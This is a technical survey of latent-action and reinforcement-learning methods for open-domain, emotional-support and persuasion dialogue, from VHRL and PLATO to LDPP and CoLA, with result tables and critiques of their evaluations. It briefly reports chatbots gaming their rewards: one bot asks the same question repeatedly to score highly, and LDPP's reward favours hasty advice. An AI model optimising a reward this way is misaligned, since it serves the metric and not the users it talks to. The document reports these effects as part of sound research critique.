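Open-domain conversation has no clear task outcome, such as making a booking or providing a phone number, for reinforcement learning to reward. Researchers have to decide what makes a conversation good and turn that into a score. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) wrote five such scores in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* and used them to train a chatbot with latent actions.

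In open-domain conversation, comparing a reply with the human one is little help in judging its quality, because many other replies would have been just as good. In *PLATO*, Bao, He and colleagues (2019) tested a chatbot with and without latent codes on conversations between people getting to know each other. With the codes, single-word overlap with the human replies fell from 0.458 to 0.406, but people's overall rating rose from 1.30 to 1.50 on a scale of 0 to 2.

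Researchers also have no agreed list of dialogue acts for small talk. *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts* (Xu, Wu and Wu, 2018) defines only seven, and its three annotators reached an agreement of 0.45. MultiWOZ's annotators reached 0.884 with 13 acts.

### Five rewards for small talk

Saleh and colleagues' method, variational hierarchical reinforcement learning (VHRL), starts from VHRED, which consists of three recurrent networks. The first encodes each message word by word, the second updates a summary of the conversation after each message, and the third, the decoder, generates the reply. The model uses the summary to compute a normal distribution for each of 600 numbers, then samples those numbers to form the latent action $z$. *A Hierarchical Latent Structure for Variational Conversation Modeling* (2018) explains that VHRED's decoder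 can ignore $z$ because it also receives the summary.

The model first learned to imitate 109,000 casual conversations from Reddit. It then talked to a fixed copy of itself. Each practice conversation began with a sentence from the data and continued for three messages from each side, since longer ones tended to wander off topic. Five rewards scored the results:

| Reward | How a reply gains or loses points | Weight in the combined reward |
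|---|---|---|
| Repetition | loses points for words the bot used in earlier turns, except function words and question words | 0.50 |
| Question | gains points if it has both a question word and a question mark | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | gains points if an existing classifier links it to cheerful emojis | 0.15 |
| Similarity | gains points for being close in meaning to the user's message | 0.05 |
| Toxicity | loses points in proportion to the probability of toxicity that a classifier gives it | 0.05 |

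Saleh and colleagues trained some bots on a single reward and others on the weighted sum.

### How the reward reaches both levels

VHRL trains the policy and the decoder together by minimising one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[\alpha R^m_t\ln p_\theta(z_t|c_t)+\beta R^w_t\ln p_\theta(x_t|z_t,c_t)\big]$$

The first term is the same as LaRL's, and the second is its counterpart for the words of the reply. The returns $R^m$ and $R^w$ could come from different rewards, so that, for example, only the policy is trained to avoid repetition. In the experiments they were the same. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each level learns.

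The network that summarises the conversation both computes the policy and supplies the decoder's inputs, so the gradient of the second term also changes that network. Saleh and colleagues wanted this because they expected a policy over so many continuous numbers to learn poorly without a signal from the decoder.

Wang and colleagues objected in their HDNO paper that this "degraded hierarchical policies" to an end-to-end policy whose actions are words. They also pointed out that VHRL treats the whole reply as one low-level action, so both levels work on the same timescale. HDNO blocks gradients between the two levels.

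The loss partly supports the objection. If both levels have the same return and $\alpha=\beta$, the two logarithms combine into

$$\mathcal{L}=-\alpha R_t\ln p_\theta(x_t,z_t|c_t)$$

which is the loss for a single policy that picks a latent action and a sentence together. As with HDNO, the decoder also receives the context, so the model could earn the full reward without using $z$.

VHRL learned to avoid repetition and stay close to the user's meaning better than a version of VHRED with only word-level reinforcement learning, which suggests that it did not simply become a word-level system. Saleh and colleagues also tried a decoupled version, which trained the levels in turn and stopped the decoder's gradient from reaching the policy. People rated it well below the joint version. HDNO also separates the levels, but it did better with alternating updates than with simultaneous ones.

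These results are hard to reconcile because the systems differ in task, reward and size of latent action. A more direct test would feed latent actions from unrelated conversations to VHRL's decoder. If the rewards did not drop, the upper level would no longer be making decisions that affect them.

### What the rewards changed

Training with each of the five rewards improved the behaviour that reward measured. The untuned VHRED used a swear word in 1.5% of its replies to 10,000 test messages, and training against toxicity cut that rate by more than two thirds. Word-level training did as well as VHRL on toxicity and sentiment, which depend heavily on individual words.

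A better score did not always mean better conversation. In one printed exchange, the VHRL bot trained with the toxicity reward responds to an insult by mentioning how much time it spends in its sunroom, which is harmless but unrelated to the insult.

To find out what people thought, Saleh and colleagues recruited 100 crowd workers for two studies. The workers chatted freely with each bot for at least three turns, then rated its quality, fluency, diversity and responsiveness from 1 to 7. The first study compared the single rewards. These are the sums of the four ratings:

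| Reward | Word-level training | VHRL |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 9.80 | 14.14 |
| Repetition | 11.92 | 13.12 |
| Toxicity | 11.98 | 12.82 |
| Sentiment | 12.43 | 12.28 |
| Similarity | 12.10 | 11.14 |

VHRL did better on three rewards and worse on two. The largest gap is for questions, where the word-level bot had learned to ask the same question repeatedly. This gave it a higher reward than VHRL but the lowest human rating in the study.

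The second study compared training methods, using the combined reward wherever there was reinforcement learning:

| Bot | Sum of ratings | Chat length |
|---|---|---|
| VHRL | 14.49 | 12.84 |
| VHRED, no reinforcement learning | 14.27 | 10.94 |
| VHRED, word-level reinforcement learning | 13.84 | 11.60 |
| Transformer, no reinforcement learning | 12.36 | 11.28 |
| VHRL, decoupled | 12.24 | 12.14 |

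VHRL received the highest ratings, but its lead over the untuned VHRED was only 0.22 points across four seven-point scales, and the paper gives no margins of error. The result is consistent with the modest claim that VHRL can make a bot more polite and less repetitive without making people like it less. Word-level training lowered the ratings slightly.

Longer chats may not mean that people were more engaged, although Saleh and colleagues interpreted VHRL's longer chats that way. The longest chats in their first study, at 12.98, were with the word-level bot that kept repeating its question.

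### Choosing a reward or setting a latent action

Saleh and colleagues controlled their bots through the reward, which changes the whole model during training. This differs from setting a latent action, which changes one reply without changing the model.

Suppose a user writes that they have just lost their job. An operator might want the bot to ask a question now and listen two turns later. The bot trained to ask questions would ask more of them in every conversation, and the operator could not switch this off for one turn or guarantee a question when one was needed. In a printed chat, this bot replies "i'm in the same boat" once and asks a question in each of its other three replies.

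Changing the trait also requires switching to a separately trained model, in which the same latent action may have a different effect.

In their VHRL experiments, Saleh and colleagues tested only control through the reward. They did not examine what the latent actions encoded or set any by hand. The latent actions may have held little information even before reinforcement learning. Chow, Tulepbergenov and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management*, warn that VHRED's training loss allows the decoder to ignore the latent actions (posterior collapse).

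The reward is still useful for properties a developer always wants, such as not swearing. The developer also doesn't have to interpret the latent space, only check the replies.

### Seven acts with names

A year before VHRL, Xu and colleagues built an open-domain system in which an operator could choose the type of each reply. Its policy picks one of seven dialogue acts. Six of them combine a choice of context (stay in the current one or switch to a new one) with a choice of form (statement, question or answer). The seventh covers everything else, such as greetings and thanks.

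Annotators labelled the dialogue acts in 500 conversations from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum. A classifier trained on these labels tagged about nine million more conversations. It labelled 70.1% of utterances correctly, compared with roughly 56% for always guessing the most common act. The decoder receives the chosen act as a special word in front of the last two messages.

Xu and colleagues got an idea of what keeps people talking from the labelled conversations. At least one change of context occurred in 78.2% of them, and people stayed in a context for an average of 3.39 turns.

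For reinforcement learning, two copies of the system talked to each other. The reward for an act was

$$r=0.67\,\mathbb{E}[\text{length}]+0.33\,\mathbb{E}[\text{relevance}]$$

where both averages came from simulating ten continuations of the conversation. A simulation ended after 20 turns or when the replies became repetitive. Only the policy learned from the reward, while the decoder stayed fixed.

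Five people then held 100 conversations with each of three bots, and separate judges rated single replies. The comparison system used word-level reinforcement learning.

| | Word-level system | Acts, imitation only | Acts after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, two bots talking | 4.36 | 7.36 | 7.87 |
| Turns, person and bot | 4.54 | 5.24 | 5.58 |
| Replies rated irrelevant or broken | 39.3% | 27.9% | 34.1% |
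| Replies rated informative and interesting | 14.2% | 24.4% | 27.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the acts themselves. Reinforcement learning lengthened conversations a little further, mainly by changing the subject more often. When two bots talked, the share of conversations with a change of context rose from 65.4% to 94.4%. The replies became more interesting but also more often irrelevant, and the average rating fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.93 out of 2. A reward based mostly on length encourages longer conversations even if the replies become less relevant.

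Xu and colleagues came closer to an intervention test than Saleh and colleagues did. They set each act by hand in the test conversations and measured the replies. When the act was a statement that changes the context, 16.8% of the words were new to the conversation and replies averaged 8.2 words, compared with 9.1% and 5.6 words for a statement that stays in context. The acts therefore affect the replies in the intended direction. But they did not count how many replies under a question act were questions, or how many replies under a context-changing act changed the context.

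The boundary between the acts is also blurry. In one example, a user mentions being on holiday and the bot asks about their plans for it. The system labels this as a question that switches context, although many people would say it continues the same topic.

The short list makes control less precise. More than half of the labelled utterances were statements that stay in context, a category that covers giving information, making suggestions and commenting, so an operator could not use it to ask for sympathy instead of advice. Given how often each act occurs, knowing the act provides just under 2 bits of information, about as much as a choice between four equally likely options.

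A reply can fit a readable label without being sensible. When a tester recommended ice cream for gaining weight, the version without reinforcement learning replied that it had even eaten *A Song of Ice and Fire*, a series of novels. The label was technically correct, since the reply was a statement and stayed more or less on the subject.

### Twenty codes without names

PLATO has a similarly short list, with 20 codes, but the model learns it without labels. Each reply has one code, which Bao and colleagues call a "latent speech act". They trained the model on 8.3 million exchanges from Twitter and Reddit, without reinforcement learning. To encourage use of the code, an extra training term requires the model to predict the reply's words, ignoring their order, from the code and context.

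PLATO generates a reply for each of its 20 codes and selects the one with the highest coherence score, which measures how well a reply fits the conversation. It has no policy for choosing a code, but the paper suggests treating the codes as actions for reinforcement learning in future work.

The codes made replies more informative. In conversations between people getting to know each other, judges rated informativeness at 1.70 with codes and 1.04 without, on the same scale of 0 to 2. In everyday conversations, the gain was smaller, from 1.03 to 1.23. Part of the benefit may come from having 20 drafts to choose from, regardless of how the drafts differ.

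Much less is known about what the codes mean. Bao and colleagues printed several replies to each of a few messages, but did not label them with code numbers. In one example, a user plans to walk into the Appalachian mountains and never come back. In one reply the speaker has been there and found it beautiful, and in another the speaker has never been but has heard it is nice. These replies differ more in content than in speech act. The decoder and the inference network both receive the context, so the same code could mean different things in different conversations. An operator could pick the best of the 20 candidate replies, as with LIDM, but could not write a rule for a given code in advance.

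*PLATO-2* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2020) enlarged the model from 132 million to 1.6 billion parameters and kept the 20 codes. A separate model now scored the drafts. In 50 comparisons with the first-stage model, which had no codes, judges found the full system more engaging 16 times and less engaging 3 times, with 31 ties. The paper still did not explain what any code meant. The team recommended the first-stage model for task-oriented dialogue, since goal-directed conversations leave less room for different replies.

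### A named region for each trait

Chow and colleagues used rewards to give parts of a latent space a name. They first trained a general chatbot, with a weaker divergence penalty than VHRED's so that the decoder would depend on the latent variable. They then kept the decoder fixed and trained a separate latent distribution for each trait, such as asking questions or expressing joy. Each of these "experts" learned from a reward for its own trait:

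$$\max_{G_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim G_i(z|c),\;x\sim p(x|z)}\big[\ell_i(c,x)\big]$$

Here $G_i$ is the latent distribution of expert $i$, and $\ell_i$ scores how strongly a reply shows the trait. For the question expert, the score is 1 if the reply is a question and 0 otherwise. An operator who wants a question can draw the latent action from that expert for one turn, then switch to another expert for the next.

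The researchers tested each expert on 100 conversations and compared it with PPLM, an earlier steering method, and with a transformer retrained from end to end for the trait. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between rows:

| Trait | Latent expert | PPLM | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Positive sentiment | 3.34 | 0.46 | 3.53 |
| Avoids repeating earlier content | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
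| Matches the user's sentiment | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

This is a form of intervention test. For the first two traits, changing only the latent distribution worked almost as well as retraining the whole model. Matching the user's sentiment was harder, perhaps because it depends on the conversation as well as the reply. The same scoring functions were used for training and evaluation, so human ratings would have been stronger evidence.

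At each turn, every expert generates a reply and a manager selects one. Reinforcement learning trains the manager to improve the user's mood but does not change the experts, so their names still describe them. With a language model simulating the user, the best manager reached an average user sentiment of 0.12, compared with 0.05 for VHRL. In this comparison, VHRL was also optimising rewards for its own traits, and no people took part.

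*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management* (Gupta, Chow and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to learning from recorded conversations. Some of its methods start with the general chatbot's latent distribution and train it directly on user satisfaction. One version penalises the new distribution for moving far from the original, which helps keep the language fluent. But the new distribution isn't tied to a particular trait, so an operator would again have to read its replies to learn what it does.

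## Latent strategies for persuasion and emotional support (LDPP, 2024)

In emotional support and persuasion, a system has to lead the conversation towards a goal, such as easing someone's distress or obtaining a donation to charity. Large language models often do this badly because their training encourages them to follow the user's lead. One remedy is a small planner that picks a strategy at each turn and passes it to a frozen language model, which writes the response. In LDPP (latent dialogue policy planning), He and colleagues made the strategy a latent action learned from recorded conversations. An earlier system, PPDPP (plug-and-play dialogue policy planner), also pairs a planner with a frozen language model, but its planner chooses from a set of named strategies.

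### Eight strategies with written instructions

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, built PPDPP for emotional support, price negotiation and tutoring. For emotional support, its planner picks one of eight strategies that came with ESConv, a dataset of 1,300 support conversations. Each strategy has a written instruction, which goes into the language model's prompt. Four of them are:

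| Strategy | What the instruction asks for |
|---|---|
| Question | asking the person to say more about the situation |
| Reflection of feelings | acknowledging the person's feelings |
| Self-disclosure | a statement that relates to the person's situation |
| Providing suggestions | suggestions about the situation |

The planner is a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model far smaller than a chatbot. It first learns to predict the strategies that human annotators assigned to the recorded responses. It then trains by reinforcement learning with three copies of ChatGPT. One plays the therapist and receives the instruction, another plays the patient, and the third judges after every turn whether the patient feels worse, the same or better, or whether the patient's problem is solved.

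The judge answers ten times, and each answer is scored −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. For example, six answers of "better" (0.5) and four of "solved" (1) average 0.7. An average above 0.5 ends the conversation as a success, and each turn that leaves it unfinished incurs a penalty of 0.1. The policy gradient updates only the planner.

On 130 test cases, ChatGPT without a planner succeeded in 76.9% of conversations. PPDPP succeeded in 73.1% after imitation and 84.6% after reinforcement learning. When Deng and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, it reached 83.8%, which is one fewer successful conversation. Readable strategies therefore needed a list and eight instructions, but the labelled conversations added hardly any benefit.

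This system might log a conversation as "question, question, reflection of feelings, providing suggestions". An operator who wants the system to listen more could remove "providing suggestions" from the planner's options for the first three turns. That would work only if the language model follows the planner's instructions, and Deng and colleagues did not count how often each instruction produced the intended kind of response.

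Short, general instructions also have a drawback. In a human comparison, PPDPP beat Ask-an-Expert overall but lost to it on comforting (14% wins, 27% losses). Ask-an-Expert has a second language model write new advice for every turn, and Deng and colleagues noted that its instructions were more detailed.

He et al. objected to such lists for similar reasons, calling them coarse, independent of context, time-consuming for experts to write, and possibly incomplete. "Providing suggestions" covers both advising someone to talk to a partner and recommending a study timetable. A planner that picks one strategy per turn also misses combinations. In *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, Bai, Chen, et al. (2025) found more than one strategy in 2,525 of ESConv's 13,767 supporter responses (18%), and as many as seven in a single response.

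### Discover, copy, improve

LDPP learns its strategies in the first of three training stages. An encoder, also built on RoBERTa, receives only a recorded response and assigns the 24 codes in a codebook weights that sum to 1. The weighted average of the codes' vectors is the latent action. An adapter converts it into a few extra input vectors for the frozen language model, which has to reconstruct the response from these and the conversation so far. This stage trains the encoder, the codebook and the adapter together.

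As in LAVA, a response gets the same latent action in every context. But the language model also receives the context, so a latent action can still mean different things in different conversations or go unused.

In the second stage, the planner learns to predict the encoder's weights from only the conversation before the response. ChatGPT rated every recorded turn beforehand, and for emotional support the planner learns only from responses rated above 0.1. For persuasion the threshold is −1.1, below the lowest possible rating, so the planner learns from every response.

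The third stage is offline reinforcement learning. As in the 2022 study of LAVA, a critic estimates the expected return $Q(c,z)$, here for latent action $z$ in context $c$. A second network estimates $V(c)$, the expected return for the context in general. Their difference, the advantage $A=Q-V$, is positive when a choice was better than expected. The planner and the adapter then minimise

$$-\,e^{\tau A(c,z)}\log p(z|c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\,e^{A(c,z)}\log p(x|z,c)$$

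where $x$ is the recorded response and $\tau$ sets how selective the planner is. Both losses are imitation with weights. For the adapter, a response with an advantage of 0.5 has a weight of 1.65 and one with an advantage of −0.5 has a weight of 0.61, so the better response counts 2.7 times as much. The system never tries a response of its own and learns from the result.

The language model stays frozen throughout, which protects its fluency, but the adapter keeps changing in the third stage, so the same latent action can have a different effect afterwards, as in HDNO. In *Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a planner produces 64 continuous numbers, which a matrix expands into two input vectors for a frozen language model. The matrix is also frozen during reinforcement learning, so the effect of an action in a given context cannot change. In simulated social situations,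 this method raised a small Llama model's score from 3.24 to 3.59, compared with 3.53 for GPT-4. However, it has no discrete codes to interpret, and Li and colleagues left for future work the question of whether the 64-dimensional space has any structure.

### Half of one code, a third of another

The original method behind LDPP's codebook, the VQ-VAE, replaces the encoder's output with the nearest code, so every response gets exactly one. He and colleagues used a weighted sum instead:

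$$z=\sum_{k=1}^{24} p_k(x)\,e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the vector of code $k$ and $p_k(x)$ is its weight for response $x$. In live use, the planner supplies the weights.

Suppose the response is "That sounds exhausting. When did it last happen? You could warn them beforehand next time." The encoder might give it a weight of 0.5 on a code for sympathy, 0.3 on a code for questions and 0.2 on a code for advice. Even if each code has a clear name, no single name describes the whole response. A log could record the three weights, but they don't show the order of the parts, or whether the model asked a question and then gave advice or combined the two in one sentence, such as "Have you tried warning them?"

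Reducing the mixture to one code can mislead. If the three vectors are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the latent action is

$$0.5\,(2,0)+0.3\,(0,2)+0.2\,(1,1)=(1.2,\;0.8)$$

The nearest code is (1, 1), the code for advice, even though it contributed least. Such a mismatch is less likely with the much longer vectors of a real codebook, but training does not rule it out.

This matters less if the weights are concentrated. If the largest weight were usually above 0.9, a person could treat each latent action as a single code, but He et al. did not report the weights. They found that performance depended little on the number of codes, with average final rewards of 0.652 for 12 codes, 0.675 for 18 and 0.628 for 24, and they attributed this to the codebook's ability to express many strategies through mixtures. If they are right, naming each of the 24 codes would not be enough to describe the model's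 strategies, because it also forms strategies by mixing codes.

Named strategies remain readable when a response combines several of them. The most accurate planner that Bai and colleagues trained writes a strategy's name before each sentence of the response, so a log would contain, for example, "reflection of feelings, question, providing suggestions". It matched the human supporter's full sequence in 19% of responses, but a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake, because several sequences can be reasonable at the same point in a conversation.

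### Success according to ChatGPT

He et al. tested LDPP with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained the emotional support version on ExTES, a larger dataset than ESConv, and tested it on both. For persuasion they used P4G, in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. P4G has only about 800 usable training dialogues, so they had ChatGPT write seven new endings for each.

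| System | Support (ExTES) | Support (ESConv) | Persuasion (P4G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted | 81.0% | 76.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen, prompted | 61.3% | 62.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 62.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| PPDPP | 55.8% | 51.5% | 74.5% |
| LDPP without stage 3 | 62.3% | 53.8% | 57.0% |
| LDPP | 90.3% | 78.1% | 79.5% |

LDPP had the highest success rate on all three datasets, with a far smaller model than ChatGPT. Before reinforcement learning, it scored only one point higher on ExTES than the same model with an ordinary prompt, so discovering the strategies was not enough by itself. Reinforcement learning, the third stage, changes both the planner and the adapter. Without a version that trains only the planner, it is unclear how much of the 28-point gain came from choosing better strategies.

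Language models played the user and the judge in all of these tests, and the training rewards also came from ChatGPT's ratings. To check the results, He and colleagues repeated the ExTES test with another version of ChatGPT as judge. LDPP still led, with 86.0%, but prompted ChatGPT dropped to 67.5% and the fine-tuned model fell from 62.7% to 30.0%. LDPP's top ranking therefore looks fairly safe, but the percentages depend heavily on which model is the judge.

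LDPP's 35-point lead over PPDPP on ExTES cannot be attributed to latent strategies alone, because LDPP also trains an adapter to make the language model follow the chosen strategy. PPDPP relies on the model to follow written instructions, which a model with 1.8 billion parameters may do poorly. In PPDPP's own tests, ChatGPT wrote the responses and the standard for success was lower. One verdict of "solved" was enough if the other nine were "better", whereas He and colleagues required six. A cleaner comparison would give the eight named strategies the same adapter and offline training as LDPP's 24 latent codes.

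### Advice before questions

Three annotators compared LDPP's conversations with those of the fine-tuned model in 50 emotional support cases:

| Criterion | LDPP wins | Tie | LDPP loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | 6% | 62% | 32% |
| Comforting | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Suggestions | 32% | 58% | 10% |
| Overall | 26% | 56% | 18% |

LDPP's overall lead is only eight points, compared with almost 28 under the judge model. Its weakness is identifying the problem. He et al. observed that LDPP rarely asks for details and often makes suggestions soon after the person introduces the problem. They added that useful suggestions could raise the measured success rate.

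The reward encourages this. A turn after which the person feels the same earns −0.5, a turn after which they feel better earns 0.1, and a solution earns 1. The judge is told to count a problem as solved if the person "has realized how to solve the problem". If a supporter asks three questions that leave the person's mood unchanged and then gives advice that the person accepts, the rewards add up to 3 × (−0.5) + 1 = −0.5. Giving the same advice immediately earns 1. A person in distress might find the slower conversation much more helpful, and He et al. suggested that a better reward could correct the problem.

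The codes might have revealed a drop in early questions before anyone read the conversations. One frequently used code, number 14, seems to correspond to asking for an example. A developer could have compared the planner's total weight on this code in the first three turns before and after reinforcement learning. A fall from, say, 0.30 to 0.05 would have been a reliable warning only if most questions fell under code 14 and the retrained adapter still turned that code into questions. The LDPP paper does not report which codes the planner chose.

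Such counts are routine when strategies are named. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, a 2026 study, tabulates how often each of its persuasion agents uses each strategy. Names alone would not have prevented the problem, since PPDPP did no better than LDPP at identifying the person's difficulty (each won 8% of comparisons, and the rest were ties). But names would have made the problem easier to find, and easier to fix by blocking early suggestions. The easiest check is to count the questions in the generated responses, which requires neither codes nor names.

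### Six codes and their sample sentences

He and colleagues supported the codes' meaning with plots and examples. They encoded the recorded responses, assigned each to the nearest code, and drew the 500 closest responses for each of the most used codes on a flat map. They also printed three representative responses per code. For emotional support, these are the six codes and what their examples have in common:

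| Code | The three printed responses |
|---|---|
| 5 | greet the person and ask how they are |
| 14 | sympathise and ask for a recent example of an argument or miscommunication |
| 15 | reassure someone who is frustrated by a conflict |
| 17 | praise someone for dealing with misunderstandings |
| 19 | sympathise with someone who is discouraged |
| 20 | encourage someone who is building new relationships |

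A reader could easily name all six codes, but four of them (14, 15, 17 and 20) combine a type of response with a topic, which is natural for codes that have to help reconstruct responses. This makes "asks for an example" a risky name for code 14, because a request for an example might fall under a different code when someone is worried about an exam. None of the six codes consists mainly of practical advice, the behaviour that the annotators' comparison revealed.

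The selection also favours groups that look coherent, because keeping only the 500 responses closest to each code leaves out the most mixed ones, and the examples shown are representative rather than random. Even random examples would only be evidence that the codes group similar recorded responses, and would not cover the responses LDPP generates.

One could test the effect of code 14 by setting its weight to 1 in early turns where a question makes sense and counting the requests for an example. If the adapter mostly received mixtures in training, a pure code might be unlike the inputs it learned from, so the test should also include weights such as 0.5, with the planner setting the remaining weight. He et al. did not set any codes by hand, and they named the explainability of latent strategies as their main topic for future work.

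### Back to words

Several of LDPP's developers soon returned to named strategies. *Simulating Before Planning* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that picks from a list of strategies defined by experts. It estimates the user's personality during the conversation and predicts how the user would react to different strategies. A test of existing planners on simulated users with varied personalities motivated this design. In that test, PPDPP persuaded 82.5% of compassionate users to donate but only 35.0% of those inclined to reject the request. An average success rate from a single, agreeable simulated user does not show this difference, whether or not the strategies have names.

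*DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) also keeps a predefined list of actions. At each turn, a frozen language model proposes four of them, and a small network trained by reinforcement learning picks the one with the highest estimated value. With a Qwen model of the same size as LDPP's, the paper reports success rates of 96.5% on ExTES, against 90.3% for LDPP, and 87.9% on persuasion, against 79.5%. So named strategies can at least match latent ones on these benchmarks.

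The comparison has a weakness, because DialogXpert used one language model as the system, the user and the judge, while ChatGPT judged LDPP. Rakib and colleagues acknowledged that their judge sometimes ended emotional support conversations too early. DialogXpert's conversations on ExTES averaged 2.7 turns, compared with 4.1 for LDPP, which left even less time to find out what was troubling the user.

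Fixed lists were still in use in 2026. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) plans with eight strategy categories, and *DiPS* (2026) selects one of several ready-made personas at each turn for persuasion in high-stakes situations. Work on latent strategies has also continued. In *SAGE*, Zhang and Jaitly (2025) trained a language model to generate discrete latent variables for emotional state and strategy before each response. They describe the resulting control as coarse-grained and present reinforcement learning over these variables as a future application.

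Other methods also discover strategies automatically, as LDPP does, but write them as sentences. One is PRINCIPLES (2025), as described in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026). A language model holds practice conversations and summarises what helped in the form "When ..., you should ..., rather than ..., because ...". The system later retrieves the principles that suit the situation, without changing the model's parameters. Such a principle can specify when to ask before advising, which a strategy label like "question" or a latent code like code 14 cannot do.

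*Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) builds a bank of 272 situation-specific strategies and 34 general ones from 170 practice scenarios, which weakens the objection that readable strategies have to be few, general and written by experts. It gives its agent up to eight strategies at a time, though, so a reader of the log again faces a mixture and has to work out which ones the model followed.

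Written strategies learned from practice conversations also inherit the simulated user's habits, as PPDPP's planner does. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) warns that soft or narrow user models produce brittle policies, and trains its simulated users to resist. LDPP's offline training avoids this problem, but LDPP can learn only from what the supporters in its data tried.

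## Latent actions for every token of a large language model (2025–2026)

CoLA picks a latent action before every token (a word or piece of a word), whereas LDPP picks a strategy once per response. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced CoLA in *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions* to make reinforcement learning easier for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this model chooses among about 128,000 tokens at each step, but CoLA's policy chooses among only 64 latent actions. LaRL was built for the same reason in 2019, but it made one choice per reply.

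### Inferring a code from the next token

CoLA adapts the method of the models that learn actions from video, in which an inverse dynamics model infers each action from successive frames. Like a video without a record of the commands behind it, a text records the words but not the decisions that led to them. CoLA has three parts:

- **Inverse dynamics model:** receives the text so far and the next token, and outputs a code. Like the inference networks of earlier systems, it works only during training.
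- **Language world model:** receives the text so far and the code, and gives a probability for each possible next token. It consists of Llama and a small added module, and does the job of the decoder.
- **Policy:** receives only the text so far and gives a probability for each code.

The first two parts train together on ordinary text by minimising

$$-\sum_t\log p(x_{t+1}\,|\,x_{1:t},z_t),\qquad z_t=f(x_{1:t+1})$$

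where $x_{1:t}$ is the text up to token $t$ and $f$ is the inverse dynamics model. A small extra term encourages the use of many codes. The policy then learns to predict $z_t$ from $x_{1:t}$, and reinforcement learning later changes only the policy.

Unlike the ELBO, this loss does not penalise a code for carrying information about the output, so posterior collapse is less of a danger than the opposite problem, a code that simply reveals the next token. The size of the codebook limits how much a code can reveal. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) explained in *BWArea Model*, a forerunner of CoLA, that a model with a single code would be an ordinary language model, while with as many codes as tokens, choosing a code would amount to choosing a token. They also settled on 64 codes.

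In use, the policy samples a code and the world model writes the token it considers most probable under that code. An invented example shows what this means for three of the codes:

| Text so far | Code 8 | Code 21 | Code 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you need free" | parking | breakfast | internet |
| "The hotel is in the" | north | centre | south |

At any point the 64 codes can produce at most 64 different next tokens, and which tokens these are depends on the text so far. The world model receives both the text and the code, so the relabelling problem applies at every token. For example, the training loss would be the same if, in the first row, code 8 produced "breakfast" and code 21 produced "parking".

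### What the codes capture

When the inverse dynamics model supplied the codes, CoLA's prediction loss on held-out text was 0.45, compared with 1.77 for Llama. If the losses use natural logarithms, these correspond to perplexities of 1.6 and 5.9. The inverse dynamics model had already received the token being predicted, so the lower loss doesn't show that CoLA is better at prediction. But the difference gives a rough measure of how much information a code contains, since knowing the code removes about three quarters of Llama's uncertainty about the next token.

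Jia and colleagues also summed the world model's predictions over all 64 codes, weighted by the policy's probabilities. LIDM used the same sum over latent actions, but for a whole reply instead of one token. The result was close to Llama's own distribution (a divergence of 0.09), so the codes mostly divide up Llama's usual choices.

To find out what individual codes mean, Jia and colleagues drew word clouds of the words generated under four of them:

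| Code | Words in the cloud |
|---|---|
| 1 | programming terms such as "java", "python" and "ruby" |
| 2 | terms related to time, and names of people and places |
| 3 | words such as "long" and "major" |
| 4 | "give", "giving", "offering", "guide", "guidance" |

They concluded that the codes have "a degree of interpretability" and that most simply group words with similar meanings. This is evidence that the codes capture word meanings, but not what an utterance does, so a developer would not find a code for requests or offers here. Code 2 is also mixed. Each word cloud pools words from many texts, so it cannot show whether a code keeps its meaning from one text to the next.

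*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar doubt about video. Frames can differ because of someone's action or irrelevant noise, and latent actions may capture either. In text, a code inferred from the next token may record a choice between synonyms as readily as a change of plan. An inverse dynamics model that received the next twenty tokens would be more likely to record the plan. The BWArea paper left longer windows to future research, and CoLA again used a single token.

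### CoLA on mathematics and household tasks

Jia and colleagues compared CoLA with Llama on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and two text-based simulations, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (simple science tasks). They first fine-tuned both models on examples. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning. Llama's 38.2 is presumably its score after reinforcement learning, since fine-tuning alone gave 36.0.

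| Test | Llama | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0 → 38.2 | 41.0 → 42.4 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 68.6 → 68.6 | 75.7 → 77.9 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 67.9 → 71.6 | 70.9 → 74.6 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 17.0 → 18.0 | 24.7 → 28.4 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 17.5 → 15.6 | 20.4 → 21.8 |

CoLA was ahead in every row, but it was already ahead before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved CoLA's results more than Llama's in three rows, equally on new ALFWorld tasks, and less in mathematics. The evidence that codes make reinforcement learning itself more effective is therefore mixed. On Countdown, a number puzzle, CoLA learned the required answer format in 10 training steps instead of 20, but both models ended with only 10–15% of their answers correct.

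CoLA's highest mathematics score, 68.2, came from a tree search that explores many partial solutions and uses a 72-billion-parameter model to rate the results. Llama reached 63.2 with an ordinary version of this search, so most of CoLA's improvement from 42.4 to 68.2 is due to the search.

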